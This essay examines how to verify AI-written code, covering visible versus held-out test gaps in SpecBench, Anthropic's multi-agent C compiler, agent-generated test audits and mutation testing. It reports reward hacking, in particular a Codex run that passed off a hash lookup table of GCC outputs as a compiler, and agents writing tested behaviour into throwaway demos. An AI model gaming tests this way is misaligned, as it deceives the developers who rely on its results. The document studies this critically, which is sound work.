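If judgement can't be automated, people have to supply it, and there are signs that they are struggling to keep up. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports 2026 results from Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who studied what happens in companies when developers use AI. Developers produced 30% more code and 23% more pull requests, but the researchers found no statistically significant increase in completed software. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers left 35% more comments on each one, and the share of employees doing reviews rose by 14%.

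The 49% increase is in elapsed time, much of which may be waiting, so the comments are a better sign of effort. With 23% more pull requests and 35% more comments on each, reviewers write about 66% more comments in total. Longer waits also leave more pull requests open at once, because the average number of items in a queue equals the rate at which they arrive times the average time each one stays. If the increases in pull requests and elapsed time apply to the same teams and the queue is stable, about 83% more pull requests are open at any moment (1.23 × 1.49 = 1.83). Other work may have to wait for each open change or later conflict with it.

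IT Brew reports a similar pattern in a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. Agents that write code alongside a developer led to 741% more lines of code and 65% more pull requests, but only 20% more releases.

Extra tests are cheap by comparison. UTBoost cost about $1.60 per task in language model use, and SWE-ABS cost about $5 for each task on which it caught a bad patch. But these methods need a reference patch, which a maintainer with a new bug doesn't have. Running the project's whole test suite needs only computer time. According to Wang and colleagues, it would reject about one in 13 of the patches that SWE-bench Verified accepts, so maintainers wouldn't have to review them.

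## Whole programs built to pass a visible test suite

On SWE-bench, a model writes its patch without seeing the tests. People who use AI agents to build whole programs usually give the agent a test suite along with the specification. The agent writes code, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again, sometimes for days. Human programmers work this way too, and it gets much further than a single attempt. But the developer then decides whether to accept the program using the same tests that guided the agent's work.

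Suppose the refund function has two *visible tests*, which are tests the agent can run while it works. One checks that the function pays a $400 refund without approval, and the other checks that it refuses a $600 one. An agent that keeps editing until both tests pass might stop at a correct rule, at the version that drops the cents, or at a line that refuses exactly $600 and pays everything else. All three pass both tests. A *held-out test*, which the developer keeps back until the end, would catch the third version if it tried $700, but it would miss the second. The third version is a case of *gaming the tests*, also called reward hacking, which means satisfying the tests without doing what the specification asks.

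Real cases can be harder to classify. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that added a branch to the code of Carbon, a software library, because of one configuration in the visible tests. That branch might be what the library needs, or it might fail for every other configuration.

### SpecBench's two test suites

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far results on visible and held-out tests can diverge. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference implementation) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The agent gets a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and visible tests that check features one at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features, and the specification warns that people will use the program that way. In total, there are 1,779 visible tests and 2,783 held-out ones. The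 reference implementations pass all of them, so the tests can be satisfied, but they could still be flawed, since the human fixes in SWE-bench also pass its flawed tests.

The main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 38 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.2-Codex), Anthropic's Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6) and the open-source tool OpenCode with several other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. An outer program ran each agent repeatedly and decided which version of the code it should improve next, using one of three search strategies:

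- Linear always improves the latest version and returns the last one.
- Autoresearch also follows a single chain, but keeps the version with the best visible score.
- AIDE keeps a tree of versions and extends the most promising one, so it can abandon a line of work and go back to an earlier one.

The experiments took about 2,000 runs and $39,000 in model use.

### Near-perfect visible scores

Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, while held-out scores varied a lot. For Claude Code, the gap between the two was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. Codex got its best held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode, however, had its largest gap with AIDE, so none of the strategies works for every agent.

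More search didn't remove the gap either. Zhao and colleagues tracked it at every step, and the typical gap never reached zero for any agent. The worst tenth of runs often got worse as the search went on. In an earlier version of their work, they found the same pattern when agents optimised code for graphics processors. The agents could see how fast each piece ran alone, while the held-out measure was the speed of a full training run. After 10 steps, the share of tasks that had improved on the visible measure was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that had improved on the held-out one. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points.

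Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, which a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation. The kernel is about 73 times as long as the JSON parser, so the trend line rises by about 50 points over the whole range. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

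The trend may be mostly due to sparser testing rather than program length. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or one test per 96 lines. The long tasks average 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or one per 844. A team that writes tests in proportion to its code might see a much weaker trend.

### A compiler that looks up its answers

One task is to write a C compiler, a program that translates source code in the language C into instructions a processor can run. The visible suite has 46 small C programs with known outputs. In one run, Codex compiled these programs with GCC, the standard compiler already on the machine, and recorded what each one printed. It stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, indexed by a hash (a short fingerprint) of the source code. The finished "compiler" hashes its input, looks up the matching output, and produces a program that prints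 it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

Selecting attempts this way can turn a rare exploit into a common result. If one attempt in a hundred contains an exploit, a search of 50 attempts has about a 40% chance of producing at least one. Since the exploit scores close to 100%, it will outscore any legitimate but incomplete version.

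Anyone who opened the file would have seen that it wasn't a compiler. Another easy check is to add a comment to one of the visible programs, which changes the hash but not the correct output, so the table fails.

### A database whose features do not combine

The second example comes from a task to build a database that answers queries in the language SQL. Here is an illustrative query that asks which cities have more than one employee:

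```sql
SELECT departments.city, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.city
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;
```

Suppose Ana and Ben work in department 1, which is in Leeds, and Chloe works in department 2, which is in York. A correct database works through the query like this:

1. JOIN matches each employee with a department. The result is three rows, with columns from both tables.
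2. GROUP BY puts rows with the same city together, which gives a group of two for Leeds and a group of one for York.
3. HAVING removes every group with a count of one or less, so the answer is Leeds, 2.

The agent in SpecBench wrote separate code for each feature, and each piece works in its own test. For example, a visible test of GROUP BY might group employees by department number, and the code would find that column in the employees table. In the combined query, the GROUP BY code looks for `city`, which is available only through the JOIN with the other table. The code has no record of the JOIN's output, so the query fails. To fix this, all the features need to share a list of the columns available after each step, which no visible test requires.

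This program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues list 11 held-out tests for the task, so each test is worth about nine percentage points. Since 35% isn't a whole number of tests out of 11, it may be an average or include partial credit. Either way, this type of failure is much more common than the lookup table. When the researchers sorted the generated programs by hand, they found that deliberate exploits were rare.

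### Whether every gap is reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, reasoning that a program that meets the specification would pass both suites. That premise is right, but a program that fails the held-out suite may just have bugs, without having gamed the visible one. They say themselves that the database agent wasn't deliberately hacking.

Ordinary bugs can produce a large gap without any gaming, by the same arithmetic as Dijkstra's p^N. If each feature works 95% of the time and the faults are independent, a test that needs five features at once passes only about 77% of the time, which is 18 points lower than the rate for a single feature.

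*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that much of the gap comes from a lack of ability. It gave agents an existing program and its documentation, but no visible test suite to game, and asked them to write a new codebase with the same behaviour. None of the nine models completed any of the 200 tasks, and the best passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks.

SpecBench's follow-up experiment also suggests this. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite. If agents were only ignoring what nobody tested, this should have shrunk the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. SpecBench concludes that extra tests help when an agent could do the work but had no test prompting it to, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too hard for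 the agent.

Weaker models also had larger gaps, which makes sense if the gap mostly measures ability. But deliberate exploitation may increase as models become more capable. Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, compared benchmark scores under a standard set-up and a stricter one. On SWE-bench Pro, the two scores differed by less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6, 14.1 points for the newer Claude Opus 4.8, and 20.7 points for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. GPT models didn't show the same rise.

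The problem with using "reward hacking" broadly is that the lookup table and the database need different remedies. A developer who finds a lookup table should throw it away and check the agent's other work for others, whereas the database needs a better design and tests of combined queries. There is still a case for the broad use, since *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, counts neglect of unmeasured qualities as a form of reward hacking, which would include the database.

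Somebody has to read the code to tell them apart. *Countdown-Code* (2026) states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. In that study, a separate monitor looks at the solution and both sets of tests before deciding whether the solution is a hack. Such monitors still miss many hacks. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-5.2 detected only 63%.

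The gap is also a poor measure of quality by itself, so it is better to look at both pass rates. Some of the compilers in SpecBench had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all. The genuine compiler that AIDE discarded had a gap of only 10 points, but a program that passed 100% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones would be more useful than that compiler, despite a gap of 40.

All four people who wrote SpecBench work at Weco AI, whose product optimises code against a score. Weco says the product runs on "our AIDE algorithm", which is one of the three strategies SpecBench tested. AIDE chose the lookup table over a real compiler, so the results show no obvious sign of bias in its favour. Still, the comparison between strategies would be more convincing if an outside group repeated it.

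### What held-out tests settle, and how they wear out

A program that fails a fair held-out test does not meet the specification. A high held-out score is evidence only about similar cases, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and only if the tests did not influence the work.

If an agent sees which held-out tests its program fails and fixes those failures, they become visible tests, and the score will rise whether or not the program has improved elsewhere. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) points out that an agent can make the score meaningless without cheating, just by using feedback as the rules allow.

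A test score can also overstate a program's quality when the agent never sees the tests. Suppose a developer has an agent build the same program 20 times, and every version handles 60% of the cases that matter. Their test scores will still vary by luck. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score nearly 70% on average with 93 held-out tests, the average number in SpecBench, and about 86% with the SQL task's 11 tests. A developer who picks the top version and reports its score will therefore overstate its quality by about 10 or 26 points. To avoid this, the developer can choose the version with one set of tests and measure it with another that nobody has used before.

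Hiding every test isn't a good solution either. *Building to the Test* (2026) compared agents that were asked to build a software library with and without access to the tests. Agents without access built too little of the library and didn't score well. Agents with access often scored well by writing the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo, but left the library itself unused or missing.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

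In February 2026, Anthropic published a much larger experiment with visible tests. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust. They worked for two weeks without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of code. Carlini didn't direct the agents as they worked. He put most of his effort into the tests, because an agent with a faulty check "will solve the wrong problem".

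The agents started with existing compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture tests", a large collection of difficult C programs. Once they passed 99% of these, each agent took a real open-source project, such as the databases SQLite and Redis or the language Lua, and worked on getting it to compile.

The last stage was compiling the Linux kernel. Agents could share out the hundreds of separate failures in a test suite, but a kernel that doesn't start is a single failure, so all 16 agents kept fixing the same bug. Carlini used GCC as the oracle. A script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the second group of files was fine. If it broke, the script moved some of those files over to GCC and tried again to narrow down the fault. Different agents could then fix different files. Some faults appeared only when Claude's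 compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, and the agents had to search for those pairs separately.

The finished compiler built a version of Linux that starts on three types of processor, though GCC helped with one small piece of start-up code on x86. The project's page, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, lists real projects that compile and pass their own tests, including all 237 regression tests of the database PostgreSQL and 7,331 tests from the video software FFmpeg. These test combined features much better than 46 short programs do, because developers wrote them independently of this compiler to find faults in databases and video software.

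The same page includes a warning that nobody has validated the code for correctness. Claude wrote almost all of the page, which also describes the compiler as a drop-in replacement for GCC, though Carlini says it isn't one yet.

### How the compiler did on tests it had not seen

Zhao and colleagues ran Claude's compiler on SpecBench's C compiler task, which puts it next to the two that Codex wrote:

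| Compiler | Visible tests | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's lookup table | 97% | 0% |
| Codex's genuine compiler, from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| Claude's C compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% |

On the visible tests, the best compiler and the fake one are almost level.

Of the 299 held-out tests, 61 contain invalid C, such as a variable defined twice, and check that the compiler rejects it. Claude's compiler failed about 50 of the 299. If its pass rate of over 97% on combined features holds for all the valid programs, at least 43 of those failures were invalid programs that it accepted. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the torture tests, which only check that correct programs run correctly. A second cause could be that most of the public C code in the training data contains no such errors, as Derek Jones suggests in *An LLM generated C compiler*.

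The finding is useful, but the 14.5-point gap doesn't measure reward hacking, because the agents that wrote this compiler never saw SpecBench's visible tests and so can't have gamed them. About half of the "held-out" tests (150 of 299) also weren't held out for this compiler. They come from the GCC torture suite, which the agents used throughout their work. Zhao and colleagues describe the project as having 186,000 lines and continuous human supervision, while Carlini reports 100,000 lines and no active human intervention. A later version of the code could explain the extra lines but not the difference in supervision.

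It also isn't fair to compare this compiler with SpecBench's agents as if only the tests had differed. A Claude Code run in SpecBench cost about $3 on average.

### What outside users found

The first complaint came within hours. The example on the project's page, a program that prints a greeting, didn't compile on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux because the compiler looked for some standard files in the wrong place. Presumably the agents' machines had those files where the compiler expected them.

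harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an outside test, then checked the two most prominent claims. The compiler compiled all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but the build failed at the next stage, when the linker joins the compiled files into one program. This doesn't quite contradict Carlini, whose demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker.

SQLite built with Claude's compiler answered every query correctly, but a benchmark that took 10.3 seconds with GCC's unoptimised build took over two hours, which the tester reports as 737 times slower. One query took 7,432 seconds, and without it the slowdown is about ninefold. A constant delay per repetition doesn't compound, contrary to the tester's explanation that a small delay compounded over a billion repetitions. GCC's build answered the same query in 0.047 seconds, too fast for a billion repetitions, so it must have used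 a shortcut that the other build missed. Claude's compiler may have mistranslated a condition somewhere in SQLite. If so, the database has a fault that comparing query results would not reveal.

Tests that compare outputs miss several other weaknesses. Jones found that at least one optimisation does nothing, although the compiler contains code meant to perform it. Tests miss this because an unoptimised program prints the same results, only more slowly. According to the project's page, the compiler also accepts `_Atomic`, which marks data that several threads can safely change at once, but then ignores it, which a test with only one thread cannot detect.

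Experts disagree about how closely the compiler is tied to its tests. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who has built production compilers, reviews the source code and calls the compiler a competent textbook implementation. But he thinks several design choices were made to pass tests instead of solving the general problem, and he doubts the compiler will do well beyond its test suite.

Tests with randomly generated C programs at first seemed to support him. Regehr (2026) reports that the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another. These programs are full of odd arithmetic that people seldom write, so the rate in ordinary code is probably far lower. Regehr, whose research group built both generators, had Codex fix the bugs as he found them, and after 11 fixes a night of testing with each generator found no more. He points out that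 the compiler could easily have been too specialised to repair this way. Most of the 11 bugs were basic mistakes in converting between integer types, which looks more like careless reading of the C standard than a design that only works on its tests. But the generators cover only part of C, and Regehr expects more bugs outside it.

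## Searching for the errors a test suite misses

Regehr found faults in Claude's compiler by running it on randomly generated programs. A language model can choose inputs more deliberately. It reads the specification, thinks of a case that a programmer might have got wrong, and writes it as an input or a complete test. A computer then runs the program on it, and whether the output is correct doesn't depend on how sound the model's reasoning was.

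This verdict is mechanical, but it still needs an oracle, and the input has to be one that the program is supposed to handle.

### Auditing a programming contest

AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, runs submitted programs on hidden tests and accepts those that pass them all. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) reports the results of using coding agents to look for accepted programs that are wrong.

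The researchers gave each agent the problem statement and one accepted human solution, but not the official tests or the programs under audit. Each agent produced up to 50 inputs for each of 106 problems. The researchers then ran those inputs on the first 200 accepted C++ programs for each problem, or on all of them if there were fewer. In total, they tested 20,375 programs, all written by people.

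Codex, running GPT-5.4, found 589 accepted programs that give a wrong answer or crash, 2.9% of the sample. Some fail on tiny inputs. One problem is to find the length of the longest substring that occurs twice without overlapping itself. For "aa" the answer is 1, but one accepted program prints 0. Another program crashes on the numbers 3, 2 and 2 because it writes past the end of an array.

When the researchers reran the official tests on 26,682 faulty programs that AtCoder had rejected, the tests still caught 93.6%, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' inputs and 82.7% for random ones. The official tests fell short of 100% mainly because the researchers gave no credit for catching a program that was merely too slow. Codex's inputs missed 1,136 rejected programs that the official tests caught. An agent's inputs therefore seem well worth adding to a good test suite, but they wouldn't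 replace it.

### How a suspicious output became a verified error

Xie and colleagues ran eight accepted human solutions on each input and took the answer most of them gave as the expected output. At first, 736 programs disagreed with that answer or crashed on at least one of Codex's inputs. Seven of the failures didn't recur reliably, and 15 were only rounding differences.

The researchers dropped another 125 cases after checking a larger sample of accepted programs, most of which agreed with the suspect program. Of these cases, 123 came from a single problem on which the eight reference solutions were in the minority. Without the larger sample, the faulty reference solutions for that problem would have inflated the final count by a fifth.

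Using accepted programs to catch faulty accepted programs is somewhat circular, since a mistake that most of them share would win the vote. The researchers therefore also compared the expected outputs with those of new solutions, written without access to the originals. They found no wrong expected outputs among the 589 cases. On one problem, the new solution was based on the same misreading of the problem statement as the faulty programs, but a brute-force search confirmed the expected outputs.

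The inputs needed checking too. If a problem's rules exclude networks with loops, a program that fails on a network with a loop isn't wrong. For each problem, a language model wrote a validator, a small program that checks whether an input obeys the rules in the statement. The model didn't see the inputs its validator would later check. Each validator had to accept every official input and reject an empty one. The researchers also tested some of the validators on 416 deliberately illegal inputs, all of which were rejected.

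This check removed none of Codex's findings but many from the other four agents. It excluded 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs, more than the 906 that remained in the final count for all five agents. Some of the 1,094 may still be wrong, because nobody went back to look for legal inputs that break them.

### What a search that finds nothing is worth

| Agent | Model | Wrong programs found |
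|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 589 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 597 |
| Antigravity | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 576 |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 514 |
| mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 528 |
| All five together | | 906 |

The five agents have similar totals, but they didn't all find the same wrong programs. The other agents found 317 wrong programs in which Codex's search found no verified error, so the lack of a verified error didn't show that a program was correct.

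A search that finds no error is still some evidence that a program is correct. At least 906 of the 20,375 programs (4.4%) are wrong. Among the 19,786 in which Codex found no error, at least 317 (1.6%) are wrong, so the known error rate is lower by a little under two thirds.

The true rate after a clean search is probably higher than 1.6%, because there may be errors that all five agents missed. Their number can be estimated the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. Here, the other four agents together found 776 wrong programs, and Codex had found 459 (59%) of them. If Codex found 59% of all the wrong programs, there are about 996 in the sample and all five agents missed about 90. That is probably too low. The estimate assumes that the errors Codex missed were no harder than average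 for the other agents to find, which is unlikely because models tend to have trouble with the same things.

These agents also wrote one set of inputs per problem, without seeing the programs. Someone who can read the program might notice an `int` in the wrong place, and so has a better chance of finding an input that makes it fail. If that person searches and finds nothing, that might be stronger evidence that the program is correct, but this study doesn't show how much stronger.

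Random inputs reach the point of finding few new errors sooner than an agent's inputs do. On a separate set of 24 problems, the first random input caught about 65% of what all 20 caught, while the agent's first input caught about 32% of the agent's total. From the sixth input on, each extra random input exposed another 0.4% of the known faulty programs, compared with 2.6% for each extra input from the agent. Random inputs find common failures quickly and rare ones very slowly, as the formula for clean random tests would suggest.

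In a smaller experiment, the researchers collected 596 AI-written programs that passed every public example for 41 recent problems from Codeforces, another contest site. At least 63 of these programs (10.6%) had errors in their logic. Claude Code's inputs, at most 50 per problem, exposed 60 of the 63. The best existing method for generating tests caught about 51 with 50 inputs, and random inputs caught fewer than half. But the 63 include only programs that at least one of the methods exposed, so "60 out of 63" leaves out any error that they all missed.

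### Planting defects to test the tests

Another way to find gaps in a test suite is to break the program on purpose. *Mutation testing* plants small defects in the code, one at a time, and counts how many the suite catches. Here is the approval rule from the refund example, rewritten in whole cents so that nothing gets rounded away:

```python
def needs_approval(cents):
    limit = 50_000
    return cents > limit
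```

Suppose the suite checks that a $400 refund doesn't need approval and that a $600 refund does. These two tests run every line of the function, so *line coverage*, the share of lines that the tests run, is 100%. If we then plant a defect by changing `>` to `>=` in the last line, a refund of exactly $500 will need approval, which breaks the rule, but both tests will still pass.

The missed defect shows that the suite needs a test asserting that `needs_approval(50_000)` is false. This test passes on the original function and fails on the altered one. Line coverage could not have revealed the gap because it records only that a line ran, so a test that calls the function and checks nothing would also score 100%.

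Some planted changes don't affect how the code behaves. If the tool replaces `cents > limit` with `cents >= limit + 1`, the function behaves identically for every whole number of cents, so no test can catch the change. Testers call this an equivalent mutant. It unfairly lowers the suite's score and can waste a lot of time. Deciding whether an uncaught change is harmless or just hard to catch requires another search for a counterexample, with the same difficulties.

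### A Tester and a Critic

In July 2026, Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, described experiments that use planted defects as targets for a language model. The procedure is a loop:

1. One model, the Tester, writes a test suite for a Python module.
2. A standard tool plants defects in the module and lists those that the suite misses.
3. A second model, the Critic, gets the list, including the exact change behind each defect, and writes tests to catch them.
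4. The tool measures the suite again. The loop returns to step 3 unless two rounds in a row have caught nothing new or the Critic has had four rounds.

A test counts only if it passes twice on the unaltered code, and it catches a defect only if it fails after the defect is added. No model judges another model's work.

The Tester's first suite varies a lot, which makes it hard to measure what the Critic adds. On one module, five attempts caught from 29 to 45 of the 69 defects. Otterson therefore froze five starting suites for each of four modules and ran the alternatives from identical copies of each suite. Claude Sonnet 5 was the Tester throughout and also the Critic in the main comparison.

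The Critic's tests caught an average of 78% of the defects that the starting suite had missed, with module averages ranging from 50% to 99%. The interval of 59% to 94% around the overall average comes from resampling only the four module averages, so it is weak evidence about other code. The effect also could not have been negative, because the Critic could only add tests.

The study is small, with only four modules, two of them Otterson's own. It has one author, and an AI assistant drafted the text. Otterson discloses this, reports checking every quantitative claim against the stored records, and has published the protocols, records and analysis code. The study is decent evidence that the loop can work, but the 78% result needs to be replicated on more code, preferably by someone else.

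Otterson also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as the Critic, starting from the same suites. Terra caught 523 defects, compared with 457 for Claude. It cost $2.01, while Claude cost $11.14, mostly because Claude wrote nearly seven times as much. Terra's average catch rate was 17.8 percentage points higher, with an interval of 3.9 to 34.7.

However, 39 of the 66 extra catches came from a single run, in which one of Claude's replies broke the required format and another hit the length limit, so neither counted. Without that run, the difference falls to 12.9 points, and a stricter calculation puts the lower end of the interval at 0.4. The comparison covers only two models as this software ran them, so it can't show that one company's models are generally better critics.

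The most convincing difference is on a module called graph-guard. Every starting suite left 10 defects uncaught. Claude caught exactly five of them in all five runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra caught all 10 in four runs out of five. Anyone who saw only Claude's results might have concluded that the other five were equivalent mutants.

### A tiny p-value from truncated replies

Otterson's first attempt to compare the two Critics went badly wrong. It counted 217 defects that only the set-up with the OpenAI Critic caught, and none that only the set-up with the Claude Critic caught. If the two were equally good, each of these defects would be equally likely to fall on either side. The probability that all 217 fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)^217, or 9.5 × 10^-66, which is the p-value in Otterson's first analysis.

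The cause was that the experiment's software cut off Claude's replies at 16,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, without recording it. An incomplete test file is useless, so the software rejected it, logged a reason that looked unrelated and gave Claude no credit. The software set no limit on GPT-5.6 Terra's replies, which were also much shorter.

All 217 defects came from two modules where this had happened. The coin-flip calculation counts each defect as a separate piece of evidence, but one truncated reply can lose dozens of defects at once.

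Otterson raised the limit and reran the affected parts. On the first module, both set-ups now caught 68 of 69 defects, so an apparent lead of 32 disappeared. Some of that change may be due to chance, since Otterson did only one rerun and used a new starting suite. The remaining 185 defects belonged to a module on which four reruns failed for technical reasons. Otterson dropped it from the comparison, so nobody knows what a fair test there would have found. The only remaining difference was a lead of five defects to none on graph-guard, with a p-value of 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625, above the 0.05 threshold Otterson had set in advance.

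The automatic checks all missed the problem because nothing had crashed. An adversarial review of the finished analysis found it by examining why those particular rounds kept failing. A review of the draft paper by a different model raised the objection that the set-ups had begun with different test suites, so the later experiment froze the suites. The mechanical verdicts had been correct throughout, since the suites did miss those defects, but the claim Otterson drew from them was mistaken.

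The software now reports any reply from Claude that reaches the limit, and it caught three in the second experiment. Otterson points out that it still doesn't check the OpenAI model's replies for this.

### Planted defects and real bugs

Catching planted defects matters only if the same tests also catch real bugs. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Test vs Mutant* with AdverTest, a system in which one model plants defects and another writes tests to catch them. AdverTest's tests exposed 66.6% of 200 real bugs from open-source Java projects. EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests that run as much of the code as possible, exposed 44.4%, even though its tests ran more of the code.

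The gain seems to come from the details of the missed defects. With a weaker model, AdverTest exposed 54% of a sample of 50 bugs. This fell to 34% when the test writer received only a list of the lines no test had run. Equivalent mutants were a minor problem, making up 3.45% of the planted defects.

This kind of search is still limited by where someone thinks to look. When Chang and colleagues adapted AdverTest to Python, it exposed only 7 of 12 real bugs. The model had planted several defects on some lines and none on others, including lines that mattered for the bugs. When the researchers had it plant defects on every line that the tests ran but that had no defects yet, the total rose to 11. The sample is small, but four of the five misses apparently had nothing to do with the test writer's ability.

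The agents in the AtCoder study had a similar limitation. On all 106 problems, Codex wrote its own wrong solutions and used them as targets for its inputs, so its inputs targeted the kinds of mistakes it could produce itself. More varied attempts help. On part of the Codeforces set, 50 inputs from a single reply by DeepSeek V4 Pro exposed 66.5% of the faulty programs on average, while 50 drawn from four separate replies exposed 79.0%. The same model exposed 90.3% when it worked as an agent that could run its inputs and revise them.

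A more serious problem with AdverTest's 66.6% is that AdverTest and its competitors all wrote their tests from the fixed version of each program. The researchers then ran those tests on the buggy version. One bug, in a Java library for drawing charts, caused a crash when a block was wider than its container. The fix involved a call to `Math.max`. AdverTest planted a defect by changing `max` to `min` and wrote a test to catch it. That test also exposed the original bug.

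Someone checking new AI-generated code has no fixed version to start from. The 66.6% measures how well the tests would protect correct code if someone later introduced the bug. AdverTest could find a much smaller share of bugs in code that is already wrong. Chang and colleagues argue that the comparison between tools is still fair, and that for most bugs no planted defect falls on code the fix introduced. Both points seem reasonable.

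### When a generated test fails

The original refund function pays an unapproved refund of $500.99. If a Critic writes a test that expects "refused", the test fails on this function, and Otterson's rule discards it as having a wrong expected result. A test that expects "paid" passes, and it can stay in the suite if it also catches a planted defect. The rule removed 19 tests in Otterson's first experiment. It makes sense when the code is known to be right, but when the code may be wrong, it discards the tests that find bugs.

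Keeping every failing test isn't a solution either, because models do get expected results wrong. In *SAFuzz*, Yang, Inani and colleagues (2026) looked at tests from ChatUniTest, a 2024 tool that writes tests with a language model. On average, 21% of the tests for each problem expected an output that differed from the actual one. They call these tests invalid, but their definition doesn't say that the actual output came from a correct program, so some of the tests may have been right and the programs wrong. Newer models may also do better, so 21% is only a rough guide.

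One way around the problem is *fuzzing*, running a program on many generated inputs to find crashes or wrong behaviour. A fuzzer can detect a crash, an endless loop, or a sum of large positive numbers that comes out negative without being given the right answer. But it misses errors where the program returns a wrong but plausible number.

The two methods therefore complement each other. Yang and colleagues tried both on 576 AI-written programs, 336 of them faulty. Half of their prompts steered the model towards a flaw, so ordinary AI-written code should be faulty less often. Their fuzzing system found 226 of the faulty programs, or 67.3%, and ChatUniTest found 163. When they ran ChatUniTest first and then fuzzed the programs it hadn't flagged, they found 267, or 79.5%.

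The number of false alarms is less clear. ChatUniTest's reported accuracy of 63.0% implies that it flagged about 40 of the 240 correct programs. The combination keeps those verdicts, so it should flag at least 40, but its reported accuracy of 86.1% allows for only about 11. The extra bugs are probably real, since the two methods look for different failures, but the combination may also have raised more false alarms than the paper suggests.

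Settling the expected result by a vote among AI-written programs is also risky. On 15 of the Codeforces inputs, more AI-written programs agreed on one wrong answer than gave the right one. Xie and colleagues report that the human reference solutions were right each time, and they confirmed 13 of the 15 by brute force.

A failing test shows only that the test and the program are inconsistent, so someone has to check the specification to find out which is wrong.

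### Turning a counterexample into a permanent test

Once somebody has confirmed a counterexample, it is cheap to keep. For the refund function, it takes two lines:

```python
def test_cents_above_limit_need_approval():
    assert refund(500.99, manager_approved=False) == "refused"
```

The expected result has to come from the specification, since copying it from the program's output would preserve the bug. The test should fail on the faulty code and pass after the repair, because a test that passes before the repair isn't testing the bug. For a planted defect, the test should pass on the original code, which is supposed to be right, and fail once the defect is added. Shrinking the input first also helps, because a contestant will understand a failure on "aa" much faster than one on a string of a thousand letters.

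A test must also give the same verdict every time it runs on the same code. Otterson ran each new test twice on the unaltered code. A test that fails at random one time in three has a 44% chance, or (2/3)^2, of passing both runs. Ten runs would reduce that to under 2%. One unreliable test did pass both runs, and Otterson had to discard and replace a whole set of results.

A permanent test checks only its own input, so a repair that refuses exactly $500.99 would pass it. A loop over every cent from $500.01 to $500.99 would catch that repair. If an agent makes the repair, it is better to show it only the $500.99 example and hold back the other amounts.

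Mistakes in the suite can also become permanent. If a test wrongly expects an unapproved refund of $500.99 to return "paid", it will fail as soon as somebody fixes the function, and an agent told to keep every test passing may well put the bug back.

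## Generated code that works but can be attacked

In the AtCoder study, the researchers discarded inputs that broke a problem's rules. Such inputs matter for a program on the internet because an attacker can send it anything, including requests that no customer would make.

The claim to check is that the code has no exploitable flaw, meaning that nobody can use it to read, change or break something they shouldn't. Functional tests are weak evidence for this because they sample the uses the developer intended, while an attacker can choose any input that exposes a flaw.

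### A download feature that serves the wrong files

Suppose the shop wants customers to be able to download their receipts, and the AI system writes this:

```python
RECEIPTS = Path("/srv/shop/receipts")

def download(name):
    return (RECEIPTS / name).read_bytes()
```

The function adds the requested name to the folder's path and returns whatever file is there. Functional tests might cover a receipt that exists, one with a space in its name, and one that doesn't exist, and the function handles all three. But the requested name can include a path to another folder, and the function follows it. With this attack, called *path traversal*, an attacker could retrieve the file that holds the shop's database password.

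A safer version works out where the file really is before opening it:

```python
def download(name):
    path = (RECEIPTS / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(RECEIPTS):
        raise PermissionError("outside the receipts folder")
    return path.read_bytes()
```

Both versions pass the same functional tests. To tell them apart, a tester can put a marker file outside the folder and try to download it, which will work only if the code has the flaw.

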